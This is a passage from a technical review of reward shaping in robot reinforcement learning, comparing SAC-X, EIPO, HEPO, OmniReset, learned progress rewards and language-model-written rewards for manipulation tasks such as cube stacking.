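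The formula has two weaknesses. First, the minimum weight $\rho_{\min}$ is above zero, so the extra reward never disappears completely. Second, the measure of progress, $P$, can rise before the robot has succeeded even once, because $P$ is the larger of a running average of the success rate and the square of the share of steps on which the robot seemed to approach the goal. If that share is 90%, $P$ is at least 0.81, and the weight has lost most of its adjustable part. A robot that keeps approaching the goal without reaching it would therefore lose much of the extra reward.

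Some tasks need more exploration late in training, which a steadily falling weight on the novelty bonus can't provide. Chen and colleagues found that fading the bonus worked better than a constant weight on the Atari games. But one method could raise the weight as well as lower it, and its scores in *Carnival* jumped late in training, just as it shifted the balance back towards the bonus.

### A second agent that sets the weights

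*Reward Training Wheels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second learning agent, the teacher, to set a weight for each auxiliary reward. The teacher sees the recent weights and the rewards the robot earned under them, then chooses new weights between 0 and 1. The teacher's reward is the robot's external reward, so it learns to choose weights that help the robot do the task.

The researchers tested this on wheeled robots and left manipulation for later work. In narrow corridors, the adapted policy reached its target in 82.7% of simulated trials, compared with 80.3% for the policy with fixed weights chosen by experts. The spread in each figure was about two points, so the difference may be due to chance. On rough terrain, the gap was much larger, 76.7% versus 34.4%. A conventional planner that doesn't learn reached 53.3% there, which suggests that the expert weights were a weak baseline.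 On a small real vehicle, the adapted policy succeeded in all five trials and the expert-weighted policy in two.

The teacher never removed the auxiliary rewards, even though the method is named after training wheels. On rough terrain, it lowered the weight for making progress from 0.45 to 0.32, but raised the weights for speed and for not stalling from just over 0.5 to 0.65. At the end of training, the robot was still maximising the sum of the auxiliary rewards and the reward for reaching the target. The target reward of 1,000 was so much larger than the auxiliary rewards that they probably didn't change the best behaviour, but a teacher can't guarantee this in general.

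A teacher would also have no way to compare sets of weights at the start of the stacking task, because the external reward is zero under all of them until the arm stacks a cube.

### Requiring a minimum of external reward

Chen and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy. The agent may collect the extra reward only as long as it loses no external reward by doing so:

$$\max_\pi \; J_{\text{sum}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{ext}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{ext}}(\pi')$$

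Here $J_{\text{ext}}$ is the expected external return and $J_{\text{sum}}$ is the expected return from both rewards together. Nobody knows the best possible external return in advance, so the method, called EIPO, also trains a *reference policy* on the external reward alone and uses that policy's return instead.

The main policy receives $(1+\alpha)\,r_{\text{ext}} + r_{\text{extra}}$ at each step. From time to time, the algorithm compares the two policies and adjusts α, which is never negative:

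$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \beta\,\big[J_{\text{ext}}(\pi_{\text{main}}) - J_{\text{ext}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The number β sets the size of the adjustment. If the main policy earns less external reward than the reference policy, α rises and the external reward counts for more.

In the stacking example with all 13 rewards and $w = 1$, holding the cube off to one side earns 6 per step, while a finished stack earns $4 + (1 + \alpha)$, so stacking earns more only when α is above 1. If the reference policy can stack and the main policy only holds the cube, α keeps rising until it exceeds 1.

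However, if neither policy has ever stacked the cube, both have an external return of zero and α doesn't change. The constraint can't correct the main policy until the reference policy has learned to earn some external reward. EIPO makes this easier by training each policy on the other's experience, so the reference policy can learn from a stack that the main policy makes by accident.

On the Atari games, EIPO had a 65% chance of outscoring an agent without the bonus and a 59% chance of outscoring one with a fading bonus. All the games used the same starting value of α, so it didn't need tuning for each one. The gains were less consistent with a different novelty bonus, which may mean the method's own settings depend on the kind of extra reward.

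EIPO did less well in later robot experiments. Lee and colleagues found that on their 29 tasks it did better than training on the external reward alone, but no better than training on the hand-designed reward alone. A policy trained only on a sparse reward often performs badly on hard robot tasks, so requiring the main policy to match it achieves little. Their method, HEPO, instead uses a reference policy trained only on the hand-designed reward. HEPO had a 62% chance of beating training on the hand-designed reward alone.

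HEPO also made carelessly written rewards more useful. Twelve graduate students wrote rewards for a simulated arm that opens a cabinet. Two got a sign wrong and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. HEPO did clearly better than ordinary training with 9 of the 12 rewards. On a scale where 1 is the result of ordinary training with the benchmark's own reward, HEPO scored 0.94 across the 12 rewards, compared with 0.44 for ordinary training. If this holds for other tasks, designers could spend less time adjusting weights.

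But HEPO's constraint can also be too easy to meet. In the stacking example with $w = 1$, a reference policy trained only on the auxiliary rewards would hold the cube off to one side and never stack it. A main policy that did the same would earn no less external reward than the reference, so it would satisfy the constraint and α wouldn't rise. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO isn't guaranteed to find the best policy for the external reward.

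### One policy for each reward

SAC-X avoids this competition because its stacking intention maximises only the stacking reward. Adding, removing or rescaling auxiliary rewards can't change which stacking policy is best. (SAC-X also rewards each policy for staying somewhat random, which can change the best policy slightly, but this has nothing to do with the auxiliary rewards.)

The arm will learn that policy only if three conditions hold. The replay buffer must contain enough experience of stacking and of the movements that lead to it. The networks must have enough capacity to represent the stacking policy alongside all the others. The value estimates must be accurate for the actions that the stacking intention would select, even if other intentions rarely take them.

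The data can fall short because the auxiliary intentions determine much of what the arm experiences. They often lift the cube above the block, so the stacking intention gets many chances to learn to stack from above. If there were a quicker way, such as pushing the cube up a ramp, nothing would prevent the stacking intention from using it, but the data might never include an example. The auxiliary rewards can therefore influence which solution the arm finds, but they don't change which solution is best.

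The mix of data also affects how well the value network fits each situation. Suppose the cube is on or just above the block in 2% of the recorded steps. An error of 5 in the value estimates for those steps adds about as much to the average squared error as an error of 0.7 in the estimates for all other steps. A network with limited capacity can reduce its average error by improving its estimates for pushing the cube around the table, even if its estimates for stacking get worse.

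Too little practice causes similar trouble. In the clean-up task, the agent with the random scheduler got only one block into the box, more likely because the arm spent too much of its time on other things than because the auxiliary rewards had changed the goal.

Errors in the value estimates are also harder to correct when an intention lacks practice. Suppose the stacking intention overestimates the value of opening the fingers early. If it controls the arm, it will open them early, drop the cube and lower its estimate. If other intentions are in control and never open the fingers at that point, the error can persist and spread to the estimates for earlier steps. Retrace corrects for differences between policies in the recorded actions, but it can't supply the result of an action that no policy has tried.

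Lee and colleagues saw what may be a related problem when they changed how HEPO collects data. Normally, each of its two policies controls half of the episodes in every round. When only one policy at a time collected the data for both, performance dropped midway through training and never caught up. They suspect the data differed too much from what the other policy would have collected. Their version of HEPO uses PPO, which normally learns from a policy's own recent experience, so SAC-X should be less sensitive to this problem.

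Learned scheduling helps with all of these problems. SAC-Q runs the stacking intention more often as it improves, which adds experience near the finished stack and tests the intention's own estimates. But like the teacher in *Reward Training Wheels*, SAC-Q has no signal to learn from until the arm has received some external reward.

Even if the final stacking policy is perfect, the auxiliary policies still move the robot during training. The reward for moving an object increases with the object's speed and has no upper limit, so the best policy for it would keep the cube moving as fast as possible. This does no damage in simulation, but a real arm might throw the cube across the room. A designer using a real robot has to consider what each auxiliary reward encourages, and may have to limit speed or force separately.

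### Competition in the shared layers

The intentions also compete because they share the networks' lower layers. For each update, the learning program averages the gradients from all the intentions. A *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters improves an objective fastest.

Suppose there are only two shared parameters. The gradient for stacking is (1, 0), so increasing the first parameter improves stacking. An auxiliary intention has the gradient (−0.5, 1). The sum of the two gradients is (0.5, 1), and a small step along it still improves stacking, but only half as fast as following the stacking gradient alone. With three such auxiliary intentions, the sum is (−0.5, 3), and a small step along it makes stacking worse. Averaging the gradients instead of summing them shortens the step but doesn't change its direction, so stacking still gets worse.

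The scheduler in SAC-Q does not solve this problem, because it only changes which intentions control the arm. The learning program still averages the gradients of all intentions, so one that the scheduler almost never chooses can still affect the shared layers.

This influence can also be useful. Riedmiller and colleagues suspect that it helped the agent without a scheduler by drawing the arm towards touching and lifting the cube. But the arm must let go of the cube to finish the stack, so a tendency to keep touching it could also slow the last step. The researchers did not measure either effect. One could test the conjecture by giving each intention its own network. If the stacking intention then never learned to stack by itself, the shared layers probably made the difference.

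Chen and colleagues warn of similar interference in EIPO, whose two policies share the layers that process images. Improving one policy could make the other worse, so they add a term to each update to prevent this.

Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, propose checking for conflict directly. They compare the gradient $g_{\text{main}}$ of the main task with the gradient $g_{\text{aux}}$ of an auxiliary task by calculating the cosine of the angle between them:

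$$\cos(g_{\text{main}}, g_{\text{aux}}) = \frac{g_{\text{main}} \cdot g_{\text{aux}}}{\lVert g_{\text{main}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{aux}}\rVert}$$

A small step along the auxiliary gradient also improves the main task if the cosine is positive, and makes it worse if the cosine is negative. In the example, the cosine is about −0.45, so a simple rule that drops any auxiliary gradient with a negative cosine would leave only the stacking gradient (1, 0).

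Du and colleagues prove that their approach converges at least to a critical point of the main task, and they report practical benefits in both supervised and reinforcement learning. However, a critical point is any point where the main task's gradient is zero, which need not be a good solution. An arm that has never stacked a cube may already be at one, since small changes to its policy appear to make no difference to the stacking reward. The cosine is then undefined, and the rule can't identify the auxiliary tasks that would help the arm make its first stack.

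## Other ways to avoid tuning a reward for each task

SAC-X gives every hint its own policy, so nobody has to weight the hints against the goal. A designer can also avoid that work by using the same sum of hints and goal for every task, having a model learn the hints from data, or having a language model write them. Another option is to keep only the sparse reward and make early success more likely by other means. Most of the evidence on these alternatives is from 2026.

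### One reward for six tasks

The most direct challenge to the claim that shaping needs retuning is a method called OmniReset. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) used one shaped reward, with the same terms and weights throughout, to train simulated arms on six tasks: screwing a leg into a table, inserting a drawer into a dresser, putting a peg in a hole, stacking two cubes, pushing a block up against a wall and placing a cupcake on a plate.

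The reward has three main parts:

- 1 when the object is close enough to its goal position and orientation,
- up to 0.1 for bringing the object nearer to that position and orientation,
- up to 0.1 for having the hand near the object.

The two hints vary smoothly:

$$r_{\text{object}} = \frac{0.1}{2}\left(e^{-x/\sigma} + e^{-\theta/\sigma}\right), \qquad r_{\text{hand}} = 0.1\left(1 - \tanh\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

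Here $x$ and $\theta$ are the object's errors in position and orientation, $d$ is the distance from the hand to the object, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward falls off. The reward also penalizes jerky movement and physically impossible states.

These hints are unlikely to make the wrong behaviour optimal. Ignoring penalties, the arm earns at most 0.2 per step when it has almost reached the goal and up to 1.2 once it has reached it. The success test depends only on the object's position and orientation, so the arm can keep holding a cube after stacking it. In the brick experiments of Popov and colleagues, by contrast, the arm had to give up its grasping reward to finish the stack.

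Yin and colleagues credit most of their success to the states in which episodes begin. Their program mixes four kinds:

- the object lies on the table and the hand is somewhere else,
- the hand is at the object, with its fingers open or closed,
- the hand holds the object in the air,
- the object is at or near its goal, with the hand touching it.

To prepare these states, the program computes 1,000 possible grasps. It also places the object at its goal and applies small random forces until the object comes loose, which produces states such as a peg halfway into its hole. The arm learns to succeed first from states near the goal and then from states further away, as in the brick experiments with varied starting positions. These states serve much the same purpose as the auxiliary intentions in SAC-X, because the arm can practise stacking before it has learned to lift.

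In the harder version of each task, the object could start anywhere in an area of about 40 by 30 centimetres. Yin and colleagues compared OmniReset with three methods that also had 100 successful demonstrations. All three, including one that started episodes from points along the demonstrations, struggled on the harder versions. OmniReset succeeded in 95% of simulated attempts with the peg, 94% with the table leg and 90% with the drawer. It found a different strategy for each task. With the drawer, for example, the arm flipped the drawer over and pushed it in without forming a stable grasp.

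The researchers then trained camera-based policies and tested them on a real arm. The success rate was 85% with the peg, 56% with the leg and 15% with the drawer. They attribute the low rate with the drawer partly to small differences between the simulated and real controls, so the drawer result is weak evidence about the reward.

OmniReset disproves the strongest form of the claim, that a shaped reward always needs retuning for a new task. It used the same reward for screwing in a table leg and stacking a cube, which differ far more than stacking a cube and stacking a banana. It is less clear how much the choice of reward weights mattered. Yin and colleagues report that moderate changes to the weights made little difference, but the ablation experiments they describe in detail vary the number of simulated environments and the range of grasps, both of which had a large effect. With too few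 environments, the arm learned to finish the task from near the goal but not to do the whole task.

The fixed reward also depends on the choice of tasks. In all six, the arm moves one rigid object to a target position and orientation, a description that doesn't fit a task like folding a shirt. The user names the object, supplies the goal and marks out the workspace, so the goal contains most of what a designer would otherwise write into the reward. The method also needs a simulator, since a real robot can't begin an episode with a table leg half screwed in unless somebody puts it there. The researchers also did some tuning of the controls, allowing larger rotations about one axis because the leg has to be twisted, but they kept this setting for every task.

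If starting states matter as much as Yin and colleagues believe, their result also supports an assumption behind SAC-X. Both methods assume that the sparse reward describes the task adequately, and both are designed to help the arm find that reward. Training OmniReset without its two hints would be a useful further test.

### Progress rewards learned from data

Tan and colleagues' Robo-Dopamine learns to estimate progress from images and adapts to each task using one demonstration. Three methods from June and July 2026 also learn a dense reward, but from different kinds of data.

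The tests of all three include π0, a pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. π0 has learned from demonstrations and can do some tasks part of the time. It produces a movement by starting with random noise and refining it step by step. An algorithm called DSRL (diffusion steering reinforcement learning) leaves π0 unchanged and trains a second policy to choose the starting noise, so that π0's movements succeed more often.

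*DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model to score progress from 0 to 1. Picking up and placing an object was divided into five phases: reach, grasp, lift, move and place. A motion planner carried out these phases in simulation, and a program scored every moment. The program also caused failures deliberately, for example by shifting the grasp so that the fingers closed on air, or rotating the hand until the object fell. In these episodes, the score rose until the failure and then declined.

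Fang and colleagues collected about 27,000 episodes, including recordings from other sources. On test episodes, their model's scores were off by 0.081 on average, or 0.131 when it was trained without examples of failure. The average error rose to 0.259 on recordings from DROID, a collection of real-robot data. Always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.25 if the correct scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Other reward models did worse on the same recordings, but they were compared with a model that had been trained on data with the same kind of scores.

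For a new task, the model needs only an instruction. The researchers used DSRL to improve π0 at stacking cups and putting a ball in a basket with a real robot arm. When they added DenseReward to the usual reward, success rose from 60% to 80% with the cups and from 40% to 70% with the ball, an object the model hadn't seen in training. Each condition had ten test attempts, so these are differences of two and three successes and could be due to chance. In simulation, results with the extra reward were similar to or better than those with the sparse reward alone.

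The way Fang and colleagues combined the rewards on the real arm could also discourage it from finishing the task. DSRL normally gives −1 per decision until the task is complete. They changed this to −1 plus the progress score, so the arm is barely penalized for waiting close to the goal. Suppose that the arm has reached a score of 0.9, that a failed attempt to finish drops the object out of reach and leaves the score at 0.3, and that γ is 0.99. Waiting forever has a return of −0.1/0.01 = −10, and failing has a return of −70. If finishing has a return of about 1, the arm should try only when its chance of success is above about 85%. With the original penalty, waiting and failing both have a return of −100, so the arm should try whenever it has any chance of success. The experiments don't show that the arm held back in this way, but a potential-based version of the reward would avoid the risk.

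RARM, short for Reference-Anchored Reward Model, needs one successful demonstration of each new task. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to compare short video clips, using ordinary footage of people, animals and vehicles. The network learns to give two clips a high score if they come from the same part of a video, and a low score if they come from different parts, different videos, or the same part played backwards.

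While the robot practises, a program compares the robot's last few camera frames with every clip of the demonstration. If the best match is 60% of the way through, the robot's progress is 0.6. The robot gets a reward of 1 each time its progress exceeds its previous best in that episode, but the program ignores matches that score below a limit. Each clip's limit is the highest score it reaches when compared with the demonstration, minus 0.5. The researchers used the same 0.5 for every task.

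The robot can't earn this reward by moving back and forth, since old progress doesn't count again. But any advance earns a reward of 1, however large it is, so a robot that passes through twenty stages of the demonstration one by one earns more progress reward than a robot that skips half of them. This could bias the robot towards the demonstrator's way of doing the task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that covering distinct solutions remains an open problem.

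They tested RARM on a real two-armed robot, again with π0 and DSRL. The table shows successes out of 30 attempts, before training and after 90 practice episodes with each reward. Robometer is another learned progress model.

| Task | Before training | Sparse reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Take an eraser out of a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass a container from one arm to the other | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
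| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM did best on every task, and by far the best on folding. Robometer did worse than the sparse reward at passing the container, so a dense reward can hurt performance if it estimates progress unreliably.

The network itself needed no changes between tasks. On one simulated task, it also worked with a demonstration that showed a different object, or a video that another AI model had generated from a picture and an instruction. Yang and colleagues expect difficulties with repetitive tasks, in which the same view can occur at several stages, and with details that a camera can't show, such as how firmly the hand holds an object.

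### Progress rewards from the robot's own attempts

A robot that sometimes succeeds can provide the data for its own dense reward. In *success visitation matching*, the robot earns extra reward for doing what it did in successful attempts and loses reward for doing what it did in failed ones. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, define the reward at step $h$ as

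$$r_h(s,a) = r_{\text{ext}}(s) + \lambda \cdot \text{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{w_h^+(s,a)}{w_h^-(s,a)}\right)$$

where $w_h^+$ and $w_h^-$ measure how often the robot took action $a$ in state $s$ at that step of successful and failed attempts. The clip keeps the logarithm between −β and β, and λ sets the weight. If an action occurred in 10% of successes and 1% of failures, the logarithm is about 2.3. With λ = 0.05, the robot earns an extra 0.12.

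Tsao and colleagues prove that this reward doesn't make the wrong behaviour optimal if actions have predictable effects. If the robot knocks the object out of reach and can no longer succeed, it receives the lowest possible extra reward, −λβ, at every remaining step, because no earlier success can have passed through such a state. A route that leads to success also earns at least −λβ per step, plus 1 for completing the task, so the best policy succeeds whenever it can.

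The proof uses exact counts for each step, but a robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice. In practice, a neural network learns to tell successes from failures, and its output replaces the ratio. Because the researchers used one network for all steps, a robot could try to collect the extra reward by waiting in a place that only successful attempts had visited. With their usual settings of λ = 0.05 and β = 20, that reward can reach 1 per step, as much as completing the task. But each attempt spent waiting would count as a failure, so the network would gradually lower the reward for that place.

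This continual correction seems to matter, since a variant that learned only from successes recorded before training did worse. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks from LIBERO, a collection of household tasks for robots, success visitation matching raised average success to over 80%. On four tasks that π0 initially completed 10% to 30% of the time, it reached 90% success in about half as many steps as training with the sparse reward alone. On a real arm, it reached over 80% success on three tasks: putting corn in a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth.

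The designer doesn't have to write any hints, but the method can't help until the robot has succeeded at least once. One LIBERO task had an initial success rate of 1%, so the robot's 20 attempts before training had only about an 18% chance of including a success. The weight λ also needs some tuning. Tsao and colleagues tried four values on LIBERO and used one of them for all its tasks, but used 0.1 for π0 and the real arm. The robot also has to learn the reward again from new attempts for each new task.

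### Rewards written by a language model

The language-model methods described earlier follow the pattern set by Eureka, a system from 2023. When Eureka's model revises a reward, it receives only numbers, such as the average value of each term, which can hide what the robot is doing. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a simulated humanoid that was supposed to push a package to a target but threw it there when trained with Eureka's reward.

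Reward Design Agent adds a visual check of the robot's behavior. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks and writes rewards for them, then uses videos of the trained agents to score each subtask and describe what went wrong. In one round, a humanoid was leaning its body against a package, so GPT-5 rewrote the reward to count moving the package forward only when both hands were touching it.

The researchers compared the rewards on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 humanoid tasks. They also had GPT-4.1 rate, from 0 to 1, how well the agents followed the instructions.

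| Reward | Tabletop: success | Tabletop: rating | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, written by people | 74% | 0.68 | 8% | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 | Slightly above 42% | 0.47 |
| Reward Design Agent | 90% | 0.95 | 42% | 0.70 |

On the tabletop tasks, agents with only a sparse reward succeeded 17% of the time. Both automated methods did better than the rewards written by people, but they also had more chances to find a good reward. For each tabletop task, Reward Design Agent trained 20 agents, four in each of five rounds, for up to a billion simulated steps in total. Eureka had the same budget. The human rewards came with the benchmarks, and the researchers didn't describe tuning them for the learning algorithm they used. A fairer comparison would also give a person 20 training runs to improve each reward.

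Reward Design Agent's advantage over Eureka in the ratings is also uncertain. It uses a vision-language model to select rewards by judging videos, and a similar model judged the final results. If the two models make the same mistakes, the ratings will favour Reward Design Agent. However, a person can easily see the difference between throwing a package and pushing it.

The generated rewards can still contain the same kinds of conflicts as hand-written ones. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from throwing it, much like the Lego arm's reward for grasping.

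These systems still retune the reward for each task, but they do it automatically. In tests on two of the tasks, Reward Design Agent succeeded 20% of the time when it tried one reward per round and 100% when it tried eight. Automating this search saves effort in simulation, where 20 failed agents use up only computing time. On a real arm, 20 training runs of ten hours each would take more than a week.

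### A sparse reward with other help

A robot can also learn more from a sparse reward through hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method that changes the goal after an episode. Suppose an arm has to push a block to a red mark but leaves it 20 centimetres to the left, so the reward is zero. The program then stores a second copy of the episode in which the goal is the place where the block ended up, so the copy counts as a success. Because the policy receives the goal as an input, it can learn from this copy how to push a block to a chosen place, and later use this to reach the red mark.

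SAC-X learns from accidents in a similar way, but it computes a fixed list of rewards, whereas relabelling can turn any outcome into a goal. With relabelling, the designer doesn't have to write auxiliary rewards or weights, but the goals must all have the same form, such as a position for the block, and a program must be able to test whether the robot has reached them.

However, relabelling doesn't move the arm anywhere new. If the arm never touches the block, the new goal is where the block already was, and the arm can't learn from the copy how to move it. In the stacking task, nearly all early attempts would leave the cube on the table. The arm could learn to push the cube around, but it would still have to lift the cube by accident before it could learn to lift it.

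A pretrained policy can provide the missing experience because it already reaches for objects and grasps them, so it may succeed often enough for a sparse reward to work. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, 90 practice episodes with only a success signal raised π0's successes at opening a drawer from 10 in 30 to 23 in 30. Its successes at passing a container rose from 2 to 14, but its successes at folding a shirt, which also started at 2, rose only to 7.

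At a rate of 2 in 30, the robot would succeed about six times in 90 attempts, so it had some successes to learn from in both tasks. The difference may be partly due to the length of the tasks. DSRL chooses new noise up to 12 times per attempt at passing the container and up to 40 times per attempt at folding the shirt. After a success, it is much harder to tell which choices mattered when there were 40 of them. Folding also has three stages, and the success signal is zero unless the robot completes all three.

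Tsao and colleagues also found that results with a sparse reward vary. On the four simulated tasks with π0, the sparse reward eventually led to 90% success. On their real arm, which used a different pretrained policy, it did not improve performance at putting corn in a pot or opening a drawer. It also failed on three simulated tasks that required moving objects from a counter to a cabinet. So a pretrained policy often removes the need for hints, but not always.

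Teaching the basic skills also still takes work. Tsao and colleagues trained the policy for their real arm on more than 60,000 recorded robot movements. But one such collection can serve many tasks, and for each new task a person only has to watch the attempts and record which ones succeeded.

### What a new task requires

The table compares what a designer has to supply when the task changes. A success test can be a program or the judgment of a person watching the robot.

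| Method | The designer provides | The method also depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OmniReset | The object, its goal and the workspace | A simulator and a way to compute grasps |
| DenseReward | An instruction and a success test | A task similar to those in its training data |
| RARM | One successful demonstration and a success test | A clear view of the robot's progress |
| Success visitation matching | A success test | A few successes, from a pretrained policy or demonstrations |
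| Reward Design Agent | An instruction | A simulator and many training runs |
| Hindsight relabelling | A goal in the same form as earlier goals | Movements that already affect the object |
| Pretrained policy with a sparse reward | A success test | A policy that sometimes succeeds |
| SAC-X | A success test, and new auxiliary rewards if the old ones don't suit the task | Sensors that can measure the rewards, and a lot of practice |

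Most of these methods still need someone to define success. If that definition is wrong, none of them will correct it. A robot that learns from its own successes would learn to repeat the mistake, because it would store each false success as a good example.

If a designer already has a policy that succeeds in a third of its attempts, the simplest choice is to train it further on the success signal. If that is too slow, success visitation matching adds a dense reward without requiring a demonstration or a new set of hints. For moving a rigid object in simulation, OmniReset requires less work from the designer than SAC-X because there is no need to choose skills for the arm to practise.

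SAC-X remains useful when a robot has to start from nothing. It doesn't need demonstrations, a pretrained policy, or someone to place the objects in a half-finished state. In the ball-and-cup experiment, for example, the robot practiced using simple sensor intentions. A model trained on picking up and placing objects would probably help little with that task, and the robot can't start with the ball halfway through its swing. But the robot needed days of practice, and someone still had to set up its rewards.
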